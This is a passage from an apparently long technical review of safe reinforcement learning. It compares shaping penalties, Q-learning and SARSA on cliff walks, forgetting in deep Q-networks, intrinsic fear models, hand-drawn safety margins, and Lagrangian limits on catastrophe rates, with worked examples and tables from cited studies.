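Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest two other causes, which they did not test. PPO trains a second estimator, called the critic, to predict how much reward will follow. With a distance bonus, this prediction depends on how far away the goal is, which an agent with a small view often can't see. Normalizing the rewards may also have interfered.

They had expected the opposite, that bonuses would help more with a smaller view, because a distance bonus supplies information that the agent can't see. In their pre-registered test, they measured the number of steps agents took from the line to the goal and found no reliable sign that bonuses helped more with the smaller view. This part of the walk takes only 6 to 14 steps, so a small benefit would have been hard to detect.

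### Other agents that got stuck

Some of Müller and Kudenko's grid agents also got stuck, because the potentials made timeouts attractive. This can't explain the loops on SimpleCrossing, because Khabibullaev and Dandekar kept the ordinary potential when an episode timed out.

Müller and Kudenko's grid had no obstacles, so counting squares gave the exact distance to the goal. Even with that distance as a guide, agents learned quickly only when the potentials were shifted to match the starting Q-values. They ran each setting only five times, but the failures fit their analysis of the first updates.

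They also tested shifted potentials with neural networks on two standard control problems, with ten runs per setting. In Mountain Car, the task reward is −1 per step, and the potential was the car's speed. Agents did best when the shift added 1 to the reward for every ordinary step, which cancels the −1. In Cart Pole, where the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it keeps a pole upright, any shift that raised the reward for ordinary steps kept performance close to zero.

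The difference probably comes from how the episodes end. At γ = 0.99, raising ordinary rewards by 1 means lowering the potentials by 100, so ending the episode earns a bonus of about 100. In Mountain Car, apart from timeouts, an episode ends only when the car reaches the goal. In Cart Pole, it ends when the pole falls or the cart leaves the track, so the agent gets this bonus for failing, much like an agent that steps into lava.

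### Potentials on the safety penalty

A designer can also apply potentials to a penalty for breaking a safety rule. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) tried this in *RECREG* on a slippery 15-by-15 grid. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each coloured square it reached, then continued from a random starting square. It also had to follow a rule about what to do after entering certain marked squares, such as staying there for one more step. An automaton (a small state machine) tracked whether the agent was following the rule or close to breaking it.

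One comparison agent used Q-learning with a fixed penalty of 10 for breaking the rule. In the main experiments, it earned a reward of about 23 per episode and followed the rule in about 95% of episodes. Without the penalty, Q-learning earned about 33 but always broke the rule.

Goodall and Belardinelli then added potentials that depended on the state of the automaton. One version penalized the agent for moving closer to a violation. With it, the fixed-penalty agent collapsed to the safest policy and earned no reward. The other encouraged the agent to return quickly to the automaton's starting state, where it has no unfinished obligation. This improved both safety and reward.

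Both versions have the potential-based form, so neither should change the best policy if the potentials are finite and cancel properly. The formula for the successful version assigns an infinite potential to a violation, which would mean an infinite penalty, so the program presumably used a finite value. The collapse may have happened because the agent failed to learn the best policy, rather than because the shaping changed that policy. Goodall and Belardinelli take it as a sign that such penalties are hard to tune, since small changes in them can upset the balance between safety and reward.

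The paper presents these results as learning curves for a single grid, and it is inconsistent about which rule the agents had to follow. It names the rule about staying for one more step but describes an automaton with 22 states, which it elsewhere assigns to a more complicated rule.

Goodall and Belardinelli's own method trains one policy for the task and another for safety, and switches to the safety policy when an action looks too risky. With this method, penalizing moves towards a violation made learning somewhat less stable and the final policy worse, but the agent did not collapse. Encouraging a quick return to the automaton's starting state made learning more stable, as before, and the agent reached the best policy.

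## Catastrophes during training, and penalties for coming close

A large enough catastrophe penalty makes avoiding lava the best policy, but the agent still has to learn that policy, and it usually learns from its own accidents. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues point out in *Trial without Error* (2017) that an agent with no prior knowledge and no model of its surroundings avoids a catastrophic action only after trying it or something similar. In the lava walk, an agent that keeps a separate Q-value for every square and action has to burn at least five times, once from each square beside the lava, before it has learned that all five steps are bad. If its Q-values start at zero and every step has a negative reward, these burns come early, because untried steps look better than tried ones.

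Accidents continue after the agent learns this, because it still makes random moves to explore. It can also forget what it has learned if it stores that knowledge in a neural network.

### Accidents from exploration

Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* illustrates exploration accidents with a cliff walk on a grid twelve squares wide and four high. The start and the goal are at opposite ends of the bottom row, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. In UBC's (2021) lecture version, every step earns −1, and falling off the cliff earns −100 and puts the agent back at the start. Moves have fixed results, so the only danger comes from the agent itself, which picks a random action one time in ten.

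The shortest path runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 steps, while the path along the top row takes 17. Two similar algorithms learn different paths on this board because their updates are based on different assumptions about the agent's next action.

- Q-learning moves its estimate for an action towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′). It assumes that the agent will take the best action from the next square.
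- SARSA moves its estimate towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next. One time in ten, that action is random.

Suppose the agent is on the edge, six steps from the goal, and there is no discounting. Q-learning gives this square a value of −6. Stepping off the cliff from here is worth −113, because the agent loses 100 and then needs another 13 steps. Random actions make up 10% of moves, and one in four of them goes over the edge, so the agent falls 2.5% of the time. With SARSA, the average value of the square is about −8.8, even if every later move is perfect. rlbook's *Temporal Difference Learning* also attributes SARSA's safer path to the lower values it gives to squares near the cliff.

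Along the whole edge, the agent takes 11 steps from which a random move could send it over the cliff, including its first step from the start, so it falls on about 24% of its attempts. It falls about 0.32 times for every completed walk, which loses 32 points of reward. The path along the top row has one such step if the agent stays on course, and its extra steps lose only four more points. SARSA learns the top-row path, while Q-learning learns the edge path and keeps falling for as long as it explores. Zhong found the same pattern in *Comparison of Q-learning and SARSA Reinforcement Learning Models on Cliff Walking Problem*, with SARSA taking less risk and more steps.

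A larger penalty for falling doesn't move the Q-learning agent off the edge path. Even at −10,000 per fall, that path still returns −13 if the agent always takes the best action, so Q-learning still learns to follow it. The penalty does change SARSA's path, because SARSA's estimates include the effect of the agent's random moves.

The lava walk behaves the same way if the floor is dry and the agent explores with probability 0.1. Its random moves then have the same effect as the earlier slips, so the direct route ends in lava about 12% of the time. SARSA accounts for both that risk and the detour's two extra steps, so the earlier calculations for choosing P apply to it. Q-learning takes the direct route whatever the value of P.

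Which algorithm is better depends on whether falls during training matter. If the designer switches exploration off after training, the Q-learning agent walks the edge in 13 steps and never falls, while the SARSA agent still takes its longer path. In a simulator, where falls do no damage, the designer may well prefer Q-learning. A designer using SARSA can also reduce exploration gradually during training, so that the agent's path moves towards the edge as the risk of falling disappears.

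### Forgetting a danger after avoiding it

An agent that stores its Q-values in a table doesn't forget the cliff, because its estimate for stepping off changes only when it steps off again. In a neural network, an update for one square can also change the estimates for others.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) describes how a deep Q-network (DQN) can return to catastrophes it had learned to avoid. A DQN is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. It trains on random samples of past steps, which are stored in a replay buffer. Once the agent avoids lava, no new examples of burning enter the buffer, and the old ones eventually drop out. After that, nothing in the training data keeps the estimated value of entering lava low. The estimate drifts until the agent enters the lava again, burns and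 relearns to avoid it.

For example, if the buffer holds the last 10,000 steps and the agent takes the eight-step detour every episode, its last burn leaves the buffer after 1,250 episodes. Keeping every step only slows the disappearance of burns from the training batches. If the agent burned 100 times in its first million steps, about one in every 310 random batches of 32 steps includes a burn, and such batches become rarer as training continues.

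Exploration therefore causes catastrophes but also helps prevent forgetting. An agent that keeps exploring keeps entering the lava, and each time it is trained again to avoid it. If the designer removes the exploration but lets the agent go on learning, the agent no longer gets those corrections and can forget to avoid the lava.

Lipton and colleagues built a toy problem, Adventure Seeker, to show the effect. The agent stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and receives a reward equal to its position at every step. Each move shifts it 0.01 left or right, plus some noise. If it goes past either end, it falls off and the episode ends. An agent that always walks right from the middle falls after about 50 steps with a total reward of about 37. An agent that hovers at 0.9 earns about the same amount every 42 steps and can keep doing so.

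The DQN quickly learned to stay on the hill, but with further training it began always walking right. The reward rises all the way to the edge, so a network that no longer predicts the fall is likely to extrapolate higher rewards past the edge. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a robot barber that receives more reward the closer it shaves, up to the point where it cuts someone.

Saunders and colleagues found a similar persistence in three Atari games, using a penalty large enough that forgetting, or something like it, was the likely explanation. They declared one outcome in each game a catastrophe. In Pong it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders shooting one's own barriers, and in Road Runner losing a life on the first level. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most reward the agent could earn in an episode, so causing a catastrophe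 was never worthwhile. (Their Space Invaders agent clipped all rewards to +1 or −1, which ruled out such a penalty.)

Without a penalty, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents with the penalty caused far fewer, but their catastrophe rate did not appear to approach zero in any game.

In Pong, Saunders and colleagues looked for the cause by turning off learning in a related agent. This agent received the same kind of penalty, but its forbidden moves never reached the game, so they counted its attempts to make them.

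| How the agent chose its moves | Attempts per episode, still learning | Attempts per episode, learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by its probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable move | 0.079 | 0 |

Always taking the most probable move stopped the attempts only when learning was off, so random choices alone cannot explain them. Saunders and colleagues also tracked an ordinary agent after it had mastered Pong and found that its probability of making a forbidden move varied between one in a billion and 0.3. They conclude that the agent was forgetting. The comparison between learning on and learning off shows that continued learning brings the attempts back, but noisy updates could do this even if the agent had plenty of recent examples of the catastrophe.

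Recent experiments confirm that agents still forget, but most test a different case, in which the agent moves from one task to another. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned four parking tasks in sequence, with 500,000 steps for each. Two of the three algorithms, PPO and Drama, showed signs of forgetting after the task changed. The third, SAC, learns from a replay buffer and kept its performance on earlier tasks until the buffer held too few examples of them, which fits the mechanism Lipton and colleagues describe.

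For language models, *TSRL* (2026) cites several studies in which reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (training a model to copy example answers), but it still treats forgetting as a practical concern. Neither result shows how often a current agent forgets a danger within a single task. In the parking experiment, the designer removes the old task, whereas in the lava walk the agent stops encountering examples of the danger because it behaves well.

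### Lava on an unfamiliar map

An agent may also remember to avoid lava on the maps it trained on but walk into it on a new one. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) tested this on five-by-five grids with one lava square and one goal. The agent earned +1 for the goal, −1 for lava and 0 for a timeout after 50 steps. Moving carries no penalty and the agent never slips, so it never has a reason to enter lava. Its catastrophes on new maps therefore result from failing to apply what it has learned, not from the size of the penalty.

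Kenton and colleagues trained DQNs on different numbers of maps until the agents stopped improving, then gave them one attempt at each unseen map without further learning. Even with 1,000 training maps, agents could perform perfectly on those maps and still enter lava on new ones. Kenton and colleagues cite an earlier study of similar grids in which agents generalized perfectly after training on 10,000 maps.

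In one version of the task the agent saw the whole map, and in the other it saw only a three-by-three patch and uncovered the rest as it moved. Seeing the whole map helped agents reach the goal on new maps, but they entered lava about as often in both versions.

Training nine networks separately and averaging their Q-values reduced the catastrophes considerably, including with very few training maps. With the averaging, a mistake by one network rarely decided the move. Adding a classifier, trained on past steps, to block moves it classified as catastrophic also reduced the catastrophes considerably, again including with very few training maps. With more than 100 training maps, however, agents with the classifier solved fewer new maps than plain DQNs, possibly because it blocked too many harmless moves.

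Averaging did not help much in CoinRun, a game in which the agent jumps over lava to reach a coin. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because mistakes take longer to cause harm in CoinRun. An agent that jumps wrongly lands in the lava several steps later and can do nothing in between, whereas on the grid it burns one step after its mistake. Disagreement between the networks helped predict a fall one step ahead when the agents had trained on only 10 levels. It was less useful for predicting falls ten steps ahead, or after training on more levels.

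### How intrinsic fear works

To counter forgetting, Lipton and colleagues propose a method called intrinsic fear. A second network, the fear model, learns which states tend to come before a catastrophe. It retains this information and penalizes the agent for coming close to a catastrophe. The designer only has to recognize a catastrophe after it has happened.

The method adds four things to an ordinary DQN.

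1. *Two extra buffers.* When a catastrophe happens, the agent puts the last few states before it in a danger buffer. The number of states is the fear radius. Earlier states go into a safe buffer, as do states from which the agent went on for longer than the fear radius without a catastrophe. Catastrophes are rare enough that the danger buffer can keep all its examples.
2. *The fear model.* After every step, the fear model trains on a batch drawn half from the danger buffer and half from the safe buffer. It learns to output 1 for danger and 0 for safety, so its output F(s) for a state s lies between the two.
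3. *A changed learning target.* The DQN normally moves its estimate towards r + max Q(s′, a′), leaving out the discount factor. With intrinsic fear, the target is r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′), where the weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. If s′ is a catastrophe, the target is r − λ.
4. *A gradual start.* The weight rises from zero to λ over a set number of steps, because large weights made training less stable when they applied in full from the beginning.

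For example, suppose the agent burns in the lava walk after visiting the start and three squares beside the lava. With a fear radius of 3, the three squares go into the danger buffer and the start goes into the safe buffer. For a later step onto one of those three squares, the reward is −0.01, the best action from there has an estimated value of 0.9, and the fear model outputs 0.6. With λ = 0.5, the target is −0.01 + 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.59, compared with 0.89 without the fear penalty.

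Because half of each batch comes from the danger buffer, the fear model keeps training on danger states even if the last catastrophe was a million steps ago. But the even split also means F is not the actual probability of a catastrophe. Suppose a square makes up 10% of the danger buffer and 1% of the safe buffer, and the safe buffer is 1,000 times larger. Only about 1% of the recorded visits to that square came shortly before a catastrophe, but a well-trained fear model outputs 0.91 for it. A designer who chooses λ as if F were a probability will make the agent much more cautious than intended.

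Unlike a low potential beside the lava, this penalty never cancels out, so if the best policy for the task passes close to danger, the penalty can make a different policy optimal.

### What intrinsic fear achieved

On Adventure Seeker, Lipton and colleagues used a fear radius of 5 and a weight of 40, which reached full strength after 1,000 steps. All the agents with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs, while the plain DQN kept dying periodically.

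On Cart Pole with a radius of 5, some agents survived for millions of steps and others failed many times. In the bad runs, the fear model gave a warning only for the last five moves before a failure, when it was already too late to keep the pole from falling. In the good runs, it often gave values between 0.1 and 0.5, so the agent could tell mild danger from severe danger. When Lipton and colleagues raised the radius to 20, the agents with fear far outperformed those without it.

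The fear radius must thus be at least as long as the time the agent needs to avoid a catastrophe. The delay H in the formula for the size of a catastrophe penalty is related, but a longer H only called for a larger penalty. If the fear radius is too short, the penalty falls on states from which the agent can no longer escape, and a larger λ won't help.

In three Atari games, Lipton and colleagues counted every lost life as a catastrophe and used a radius of 5 and a weight of 0.5.

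| Game | Reward compared with plain DQN | Catastrophes compared with plain DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | Higher | Similar rate |
| Asteroids | Higher | Fewer |
| Freeway | Rapid improvement, while plain DQN scored zero | Fewer matter little here, since plain DQN never learned the task |

Asteroids is the only complex game in which the method clearly made the agent both safer and better at the game. In Seaquest, Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have found a policy that trades lives for points. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the main benefit was that the agent learned to cross at all.

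They also tried the simpler remedy of replaying catastrophic states more often when updating the DQN, but it did no better than the plain DQN. This suggests that the agent needs a penalty some distance before the catastrophe as well as repeated training on the catastrophe itself.

Intrinsic fear still requires some catastrophes, because the danger buffer starts empty. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) criticizes earlier methods because sampling dangerous states may damage a robot. It proposes a fear-like reward that is learned from very few examples and is meant to deter the agent from deadly states it has never entered. The paper also describes how such avoidance can go too far. A self-driving car has to avoid hitting other vehicles, but it can't drive in traffic if it tries to keep every vehicle out of sight.

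### How much reward the fear penalty can cost

Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on how much task reward the agent can lose because of the fear penalty. Let η(π) be the average task reward per step under a policy π, and η_F(π) the average after subtracting the penalty. Let π\* be the policy that maximizes η, and π̃ the policy that maximizes η_F. Suppose π\* spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, and the fear model outputs zero in all other states. The proof has three steps.

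- The fear penalty is at most λ per step, and π\* incurs it at most a share ε of the time. So η_F(π\*) ≥ η(π\*) − λε.
- With fear included, π̃ is the best policy, so it does at least as well as π\*. So η_F(π̃) ≥ η_F(π\*).
- Fear only ever subtracts reward, so π̃ earns at least as much on the task alone. So η(π̃) ≥ η_F(π̃).

Together, these give

η(π̃) ≥ η(π\*) − λε.

The agent therefore loses at most λε of average reward. If λ = 0.5 and π\* spends 2% of its time in danger states, the loss is at most 0.01 per step. If π\* never enters a danger state, the fear penalty causes no loss.

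If the fear model outputs exactly 1 in danger states, π̃ spends no more time there than π\* does. Otherwise π̃ would incur a larger fear penalty without earning more task reward, and π\* would be the better policy even with that penalty included.

Lipton and colleagues state the theorem for rewards between 0 and 1. The proof doesn't use this range, but the range matters when judging whether a loss is small. In a game that gives a reward close to 1 on every step, losing 0.01 is trivial. On a 20-step walk with a single reward of 1 at the end, the average reward is 0.05 per step, so a loss of 0.01 is a fifth of the average.

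The limit is too loose to be useful when the only path runs close to danger for much of its length. Suppose 5 of the 20 steps on that walk end beside lava, which is a quarter of the agent's time. At λ = 0.5, the limit on the loss is 0.125 per step, more than twice the walk's average reward per step, so the agent could lose all of its reward. This happens if the fear model outputs 1 beside the lava. The five steps then bring a total penalty of 2.5, while the reward for reaching the goal is only 1, so the agent does better by never setting out. The weight would have to be below 0.2 for the walk to be worthwhile. A designer can therefore set the fear weight too high, just as they can with the catastrophe penalty.

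The weight of 40 on Adventure Seeker could cause a loss of up to 0.8 per step if the best policy spent 2% of its time in danger. The loss was small in practice because the agent could earn almost as much by staying slightly further from the edge.

False alarms add to the possible loss. If the fear model outputs 0.1 on every safe square, the agent can lose up to another 0.05 per step at λ = 0.5. A second theorem shows that the loss from such errors shrinks as the fear model sees more examples, but the numbers in the proof are too large to be useful. The bound on the error includes a factor of 3,200 × V/N, where N is the number of examples and V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the model is. With V = 100, the fear model would need more than 320,000 examples before the bound on its error rate fell below 100%.

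### Safety margins drawn by hand

A designer who can measure the distance to an obstacle during training can penalize the agent for coming close without a learned fear model. The penalty can apply from the first step, before the agent has had any accident.

In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, the robot arm that reaches past two pillars receives such a penalty within 80 mm of each pillar. At a clearance of d millimetres, it is

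1.5 × ((80 − d)/80)²

per step. The penalty is 0.375 at 40 mm and 1.5 at the surface of the pillar. Despite the name "potential field", this is an ordinary cost, and the paper states that it changes the best policy by design.

A penalty for collisions alone is the same for every path that misses the pillar. Since each step also carries a penalty, the arm learns to pass as close as it can, and it can then hit a real obstacle that is larger than the one in training. The arm in this study could not see the pillars and had to learn where they usually stood. It trained with pillars of radius 30 mm and was tested with radii up to 55 mm. The table shows how often it reached the goal without a collision.

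| Training reward | Average clearance | Safe successes at 30 mm | Safe successes at 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty of 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 9.5% |
| Collision penalty of 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 8.8% |
| Collision penalty of 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 18.0% |
| Collision penalty of 0.2 and safety margin | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 89.4% |

Multiplying the collision penalty by 25 had almost no effect on the clearance, and multiplying it by 50 helped in a few of the ten runs. The pillars drifted by up to 15 mm during training, so keeping some distance could help the arm avoid a large penalty, but in most runs it didn't learn to do so. With the safety margin, all 30 runs were still safe in at least half of the attempts at the largest radius. Letting the agents observe the pillars made no clear difference for those trained without the margin.

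The margin also reduced collisions earlier in training. Half of the runs with the margin had stopped colliding in test episodes by the first check, at 15,000 training steps. Without the margin, the median run took 127,500 steps to stop colliding, and nine of the 30 runs were still colliding when training ended at 150,000 steps.

But with the margin, the arm's path was about 19% longer, and at the end of training the arm reached 93.5% of goals, compared with 99.0% without it. The missed goals were mostly at the far edge of the target area, but the study didn't establish why. When the weight of the margin was 3 instead of 1.5, the arm never learned to reach the goal in three runs out of ten.

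A margin can also deter agents from using a narrow passage. The gap between the two pillars was 64 mm wide in training, so a path through the middle would have a clearance of about 32 mm. Agents with the margin had an average clearance of 47.9 mm, which suggests that most of them went round both pillars instead. This is a good outcome when another route exists. On a LavaCrossing board, however, the only way across is an opening one square wide, so the same kind of penalty would apply to every route to the goal.

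The shape of the penalty determines the distances at which it affects the agent most. *Safety-aware Skill Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (Haque, Sutjipto and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty roughly proportional to 1/d inside the margin, for a robot arm among moving obstacles. The penalty rises very steeply near contact, which gives the arm a strong incentive to back away at the last moment. Unlike the quadratic penalty, it also jumps when the arm enters the margin. With a margin of 80 mm, the penalty at the boundary would be about an eighth of its value at 10 mm.

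These penalties depend only on where the agent is. A robot that is close to a limit and moving away from it is in less danger than one at the same place moving towards it. Nilaksh, Ranjan and colleagues (2024), in *Barrier Functions Inspired Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore include the speed. They start from a barrier function h(s), which is positive inside the safe range and negative outside it, and add the reward

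rate of change of h + k × h,

where k is a positive constant. The formula comes from control theory. If this sum never falls below zero, a system that starts in the safe range stays there.

Suppose a joint's position, s, has to stay between −1 and 1. One of their barrier functions is then h = 1 − s². With k = 1, the added reward at s = 0.8 is 0.36 if the joint is still, −0.44 if it is moving outwards at a speed of 0.5, and 1.16 if it is moving back towards the middle at the same speed.

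Over an episode, the rate-of-change part of this reward adds up to the final value of h minus the initial value, so most of it cancels, much as potential-based bonuses do. The k × h part has a lasting effect because it rewards the agent at every step inside the safe range, and most in the middle. This suits a pole that should stay upright, but a robot that should run needs a speed reward larger than what it could get by keeping its joints still.

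In simulations of walking robots and a pole on a cart, Nilaksh and colleagues report that agents learned 1.4 to 2.8 times faster with the added reward and used as little as 50% to 60% of the effort. These figures measure learning speed and effort, so they don't show whether the agents had fewer catastrophes. They also caution that the reward doesn't guarantee safety or make the agent safe during training. An agent can always violate the control-theory condition and accept the lower reward.

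## Setting a limit on catastrophes instead of a price

When the designer fixes the penalty for a catastrophe, the catastrophe rate depends on how much reward the agent gains by taking risks. The designer can instead set a limit on the rate, such as 1% of episodes, and let the training algorithm search for a penalty that meets it.

This turns the task into a constrained Markov decision process. It has the usual states, actions and rewards, plus a cost of 1 for each catastrophe and a limit d on the average cost per episode. The best policy π maximizes

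J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R is the expected return without any catastrophe penalty and J_C is the expected cost. If a catastrophe ends the episode, J_C is the probability that an episode ends in one.

### One walk in five

In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a short route that kills it 5% of the time and a safe route that takes 10 more steps, with a penalty of 0.01 per step. If the short route takes 10 steps, it returns 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 (again ignoring the steps saved by dying early), and the safe route returns 0.80.

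If the limit is 1%, the agent can't always take the short route, but always taking the safe one gives up some return unnecessarily. An agent that takes the short route with probability x dies in 5x% of episodes and earns an average return of 0.80 + 0.05x. The best choice is therefore x = 0.2, which means taking the short route in one episode out of five. No fixed penalty makes this policy the only optimal one.

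| Rule | Route | Catastrophes | Return before any penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.9 | Always short | 5% | 0.85 |
| Penalty of 1.1 | Always safe | 0% | 0.80 |
| Penalty of exactly 1 | Every mixture ties | 0% to 5% | 0.80 to 0.85 |
| Limit of 1% | Short one time in five | 1% | 0.81 |

An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that never randomizes. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this is not generally true once there is a limit. Testing an agent by making it always take its most probable action can therefore give misleading results. With a limit of 3%, the agent should take the short route 60% of the time. If it always took its most probable action, it would take the short route every time and die in 5% of episodes.

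### How the penalty weight adjusts

The usual way to train such an agent is the Lagrangian method, which combines the return and the limit into one formula:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

The agent maximizes L. The weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, acts as its catastrophe penalty for the time being. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm updates the weight using

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured rate − d)),

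where η is a step size. The weight rises while the agent has too many catastrophes and falls while it has fewer than the limit allows.

Here is one pass through the two-route example with η = 15, starting from λ = 0. It assumes that the agent finds its best policy before each update and that the measured rate is exact.

| Update | Weight before | Route | Measured rate | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
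| 1 | 0 | Short | 5% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.60 | Short | 5% | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.20 | Safe | 0% | 1.05 |
| 4 | 1.05 | Safe | 0% | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.90 | Short | 5% | 1.50 |
| 6 | 1.50 | Safe | 0% | 1.35 |
| 7 | 1.35 | Safe | 0% | 1.20 |
| 8 | 1.20 | Safe | 0% | 1.05 |
| 9 | 1.05 | Safe | 0% | 0.90 |

From update 5 onwards, the agent takes the short route in one update out of every five, so its average catastrophe rate is 1%. But its rate at any single update is either 5% or 0%, so the designer gets one of those two policies when training stops. The designer could get the 1% average by keeping the policies from a full cycle and picking one at random for each episode.

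A neural network changes more gradually between updates, so it can pass through the right mixture but can also keep swinging past it. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes how these swings make agents break the limit during training. The ordinary update reacts only to the accumulated excess, so the weight responds late. The paper's version also reacts to the current excess and how fast it is changing, which damps the swings but adds settings that the designer may have to tune.

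Measurement noise also moves the weight. If the true rate is exactly 1% and each batch has 64 episodes, about half of the batches contain no catastrophe and the rest show a rate of at least 1.6%, so the weight rises and falls even if the policy is perfect. A limit of one catastrophe in 100,000 episodes would be almost impossible to enforce this way.

### The case for limits

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym and proposed constraints as the standard way to state safety requirements. They argue that a designer can't work out before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. People also tend to write safety requirements as limits, so the designer can use the same number in training.

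A limit also needs less retuning when the task changes. Suppose a new wall makes the safe route 20 steps longer than the short one, up from 10. The break-even penalty rises from 1 to 3, so an agent trained with a penalty of 1.1 takes the short route every time and dies in 5% of episodes. With a 1% limit, λ rises to about 3 and the agent still takes the short route one time in five.

Roy and colleagues tested how hard it is to find suitable fixed penalties. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy 99% of the time. They chose seven penalty weights for each requirement and trained an agent for three million steps with each combination.

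| Requirements | Training runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | All met the requirement, and many did the task well |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 met both requirements and did the task well |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | None met all three and did the task well |

Looking at the marker hardly interferes with the agent's walk, but lava is often in its way. A designer could use a more efficient search than a grid of seven values, but the experiment shows how quickly the search grows.

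Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same case for deep learning in general. In one test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalties spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within one percentage point of the target. With the Lagrangian method, 15 of the same 20 values worked as step sizes. The classifier reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the closest fixed penalty that met the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a good penalty between 1 and 2.15. But they argue that a poorly chosen penalty changes the problem, while a poorly chosen step size only makes the same problem harder to solve.

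They also argue that limits make developers more accountable. A developer who lowers a penalty to improve performance appears to be doing routine tuning, but anyone can see when a limit goes from 1% to 2%.

Their third argument is that sometimes no fixed penalty solves the constrained problem. Suppose the task is to minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε. The answer is x = arcsin ε. Minimizing cos x + c sin x instead gives x = π/2 when c is below 1, which breaks the limit, and x = 0 when c is above 1, which stays needlessly far below it.

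This argument is weaker for agents that can randomize. In an earlier example, a quick route took 10 steps with a 2.1% risk, a careful route took 20 steps with a 2% risk, and no size of penalty made the careful route best. A 2% limit doesn't either, because the agent does better by taking the quick route in 20 episodes out of 21 and standing still in the other, which also has a 2% risk but returns 0.79 instead of 0.78. In a grid world with one limit, the best policy is always a mixture of policies that are each best under the same fixed penalty, so the main advantage of setting a limit is that training finds the penalty and the mixture automatically.

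### Comparisons on the same tasks

Recent direct comparisons mostly favour limits, but they usually try only a few fixed penalties. In *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025), agents had to collect data and then move to their final positions. They averaged 18.1 steps with a Lagrangian penalty for not finishing properly, 27.8 with no penalty and 105.8 with a large fixed one. All three methods used PPO, with 30 runs each. So an oversized penalty can do more harm than none, but a smaller fixed penalty might have worked well.

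In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) used a driving benchmark to compare fixed weights with limits. They trained a vision-language model with GRPO and set 99% targets for avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area and driving in the right direction. The table gives results on real scenes the model had not trained on.

| Training | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Right direction | Progress | Overall score |
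|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 97.8% | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Equal fixed weights | 90.8% | 66.1% | 90.0% | 0.954 | 0.490 |
| Fixed weights chosen from earlier behaviour | 93.2% | 76.5% | 97.1% | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| Limits | 95.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% | 0.796 | 0.774 |

With fixed weights, the model made more progress along the route but drove less safely than before. With limits, it got the best overall score, mainly because it stayed within the drivable area, but it missed all three targets and its collision rate barely improved. On harder synthetic scenes, it caused a collision in 14.7% of cases. Girgis and colleagues tried only two sets of fixed weights, so a wider search might have narrowed the gap between the two methods.

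They also trained language models to write short solutions to school mathematics problems by requiring correctness and rewarding brevity. A 7-billion-parameter model got 88.7% of answers right, using 257 tokens on average. When trained with GDPO, a comparison method without such limits, it averaged only 127 tokens but got 76.8% right. The limit reduced the incentive to sacrifice correctness for brevity, a problem that also arose with token penalties.

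A third experiment, on a ten-by-ten grid with lava, shows that a fixed weight may not have the strength the designer intended. GRPO divides the differences in reward within a group of attempts by their standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts in a group reach the goal, but one of them touches lava. Their rewards then differ only by the lava penalty, and the division cancels the penalty's size, so a weight of 0.01 has the same effect as a weight of 1. In the experiment, a weight of 0.01 was enough to bring lava visits close to their minimum. When Girgis and colleagues normalized the reward and the lava cost separately before applying the weights, lava visits fell gradually as the weight rose.

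### The case for penalties

A fixed penalty works with any reinforcement-learning algorithm, because the designer changes only the reward. The Lagrangian method can use the same learning algorithms, but it also requires measuring the catastrophe rate and updating the weight. In the two tests that Ramirez and colleagues timed, this added about 5% or less to training time. The larger practical difficulty is keeping the weight stable.

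Penalties may also be better when the designer wants as few catastrophes as possible, because an agent gains nothing by going below a limit. If the safe route were only six steps longer than the short one, any penalty above 0.2 would make the agent take the safe route every time. With a 1% limit and no penalty, it would still take the short route one time in five. Ray and colleagues defend limits by arguing that safety requirements usually have a point beyond which further improvement stops being useful. That seems reasonable for a requirement such as a speed limit, but less so when the catastrophes are deaths.

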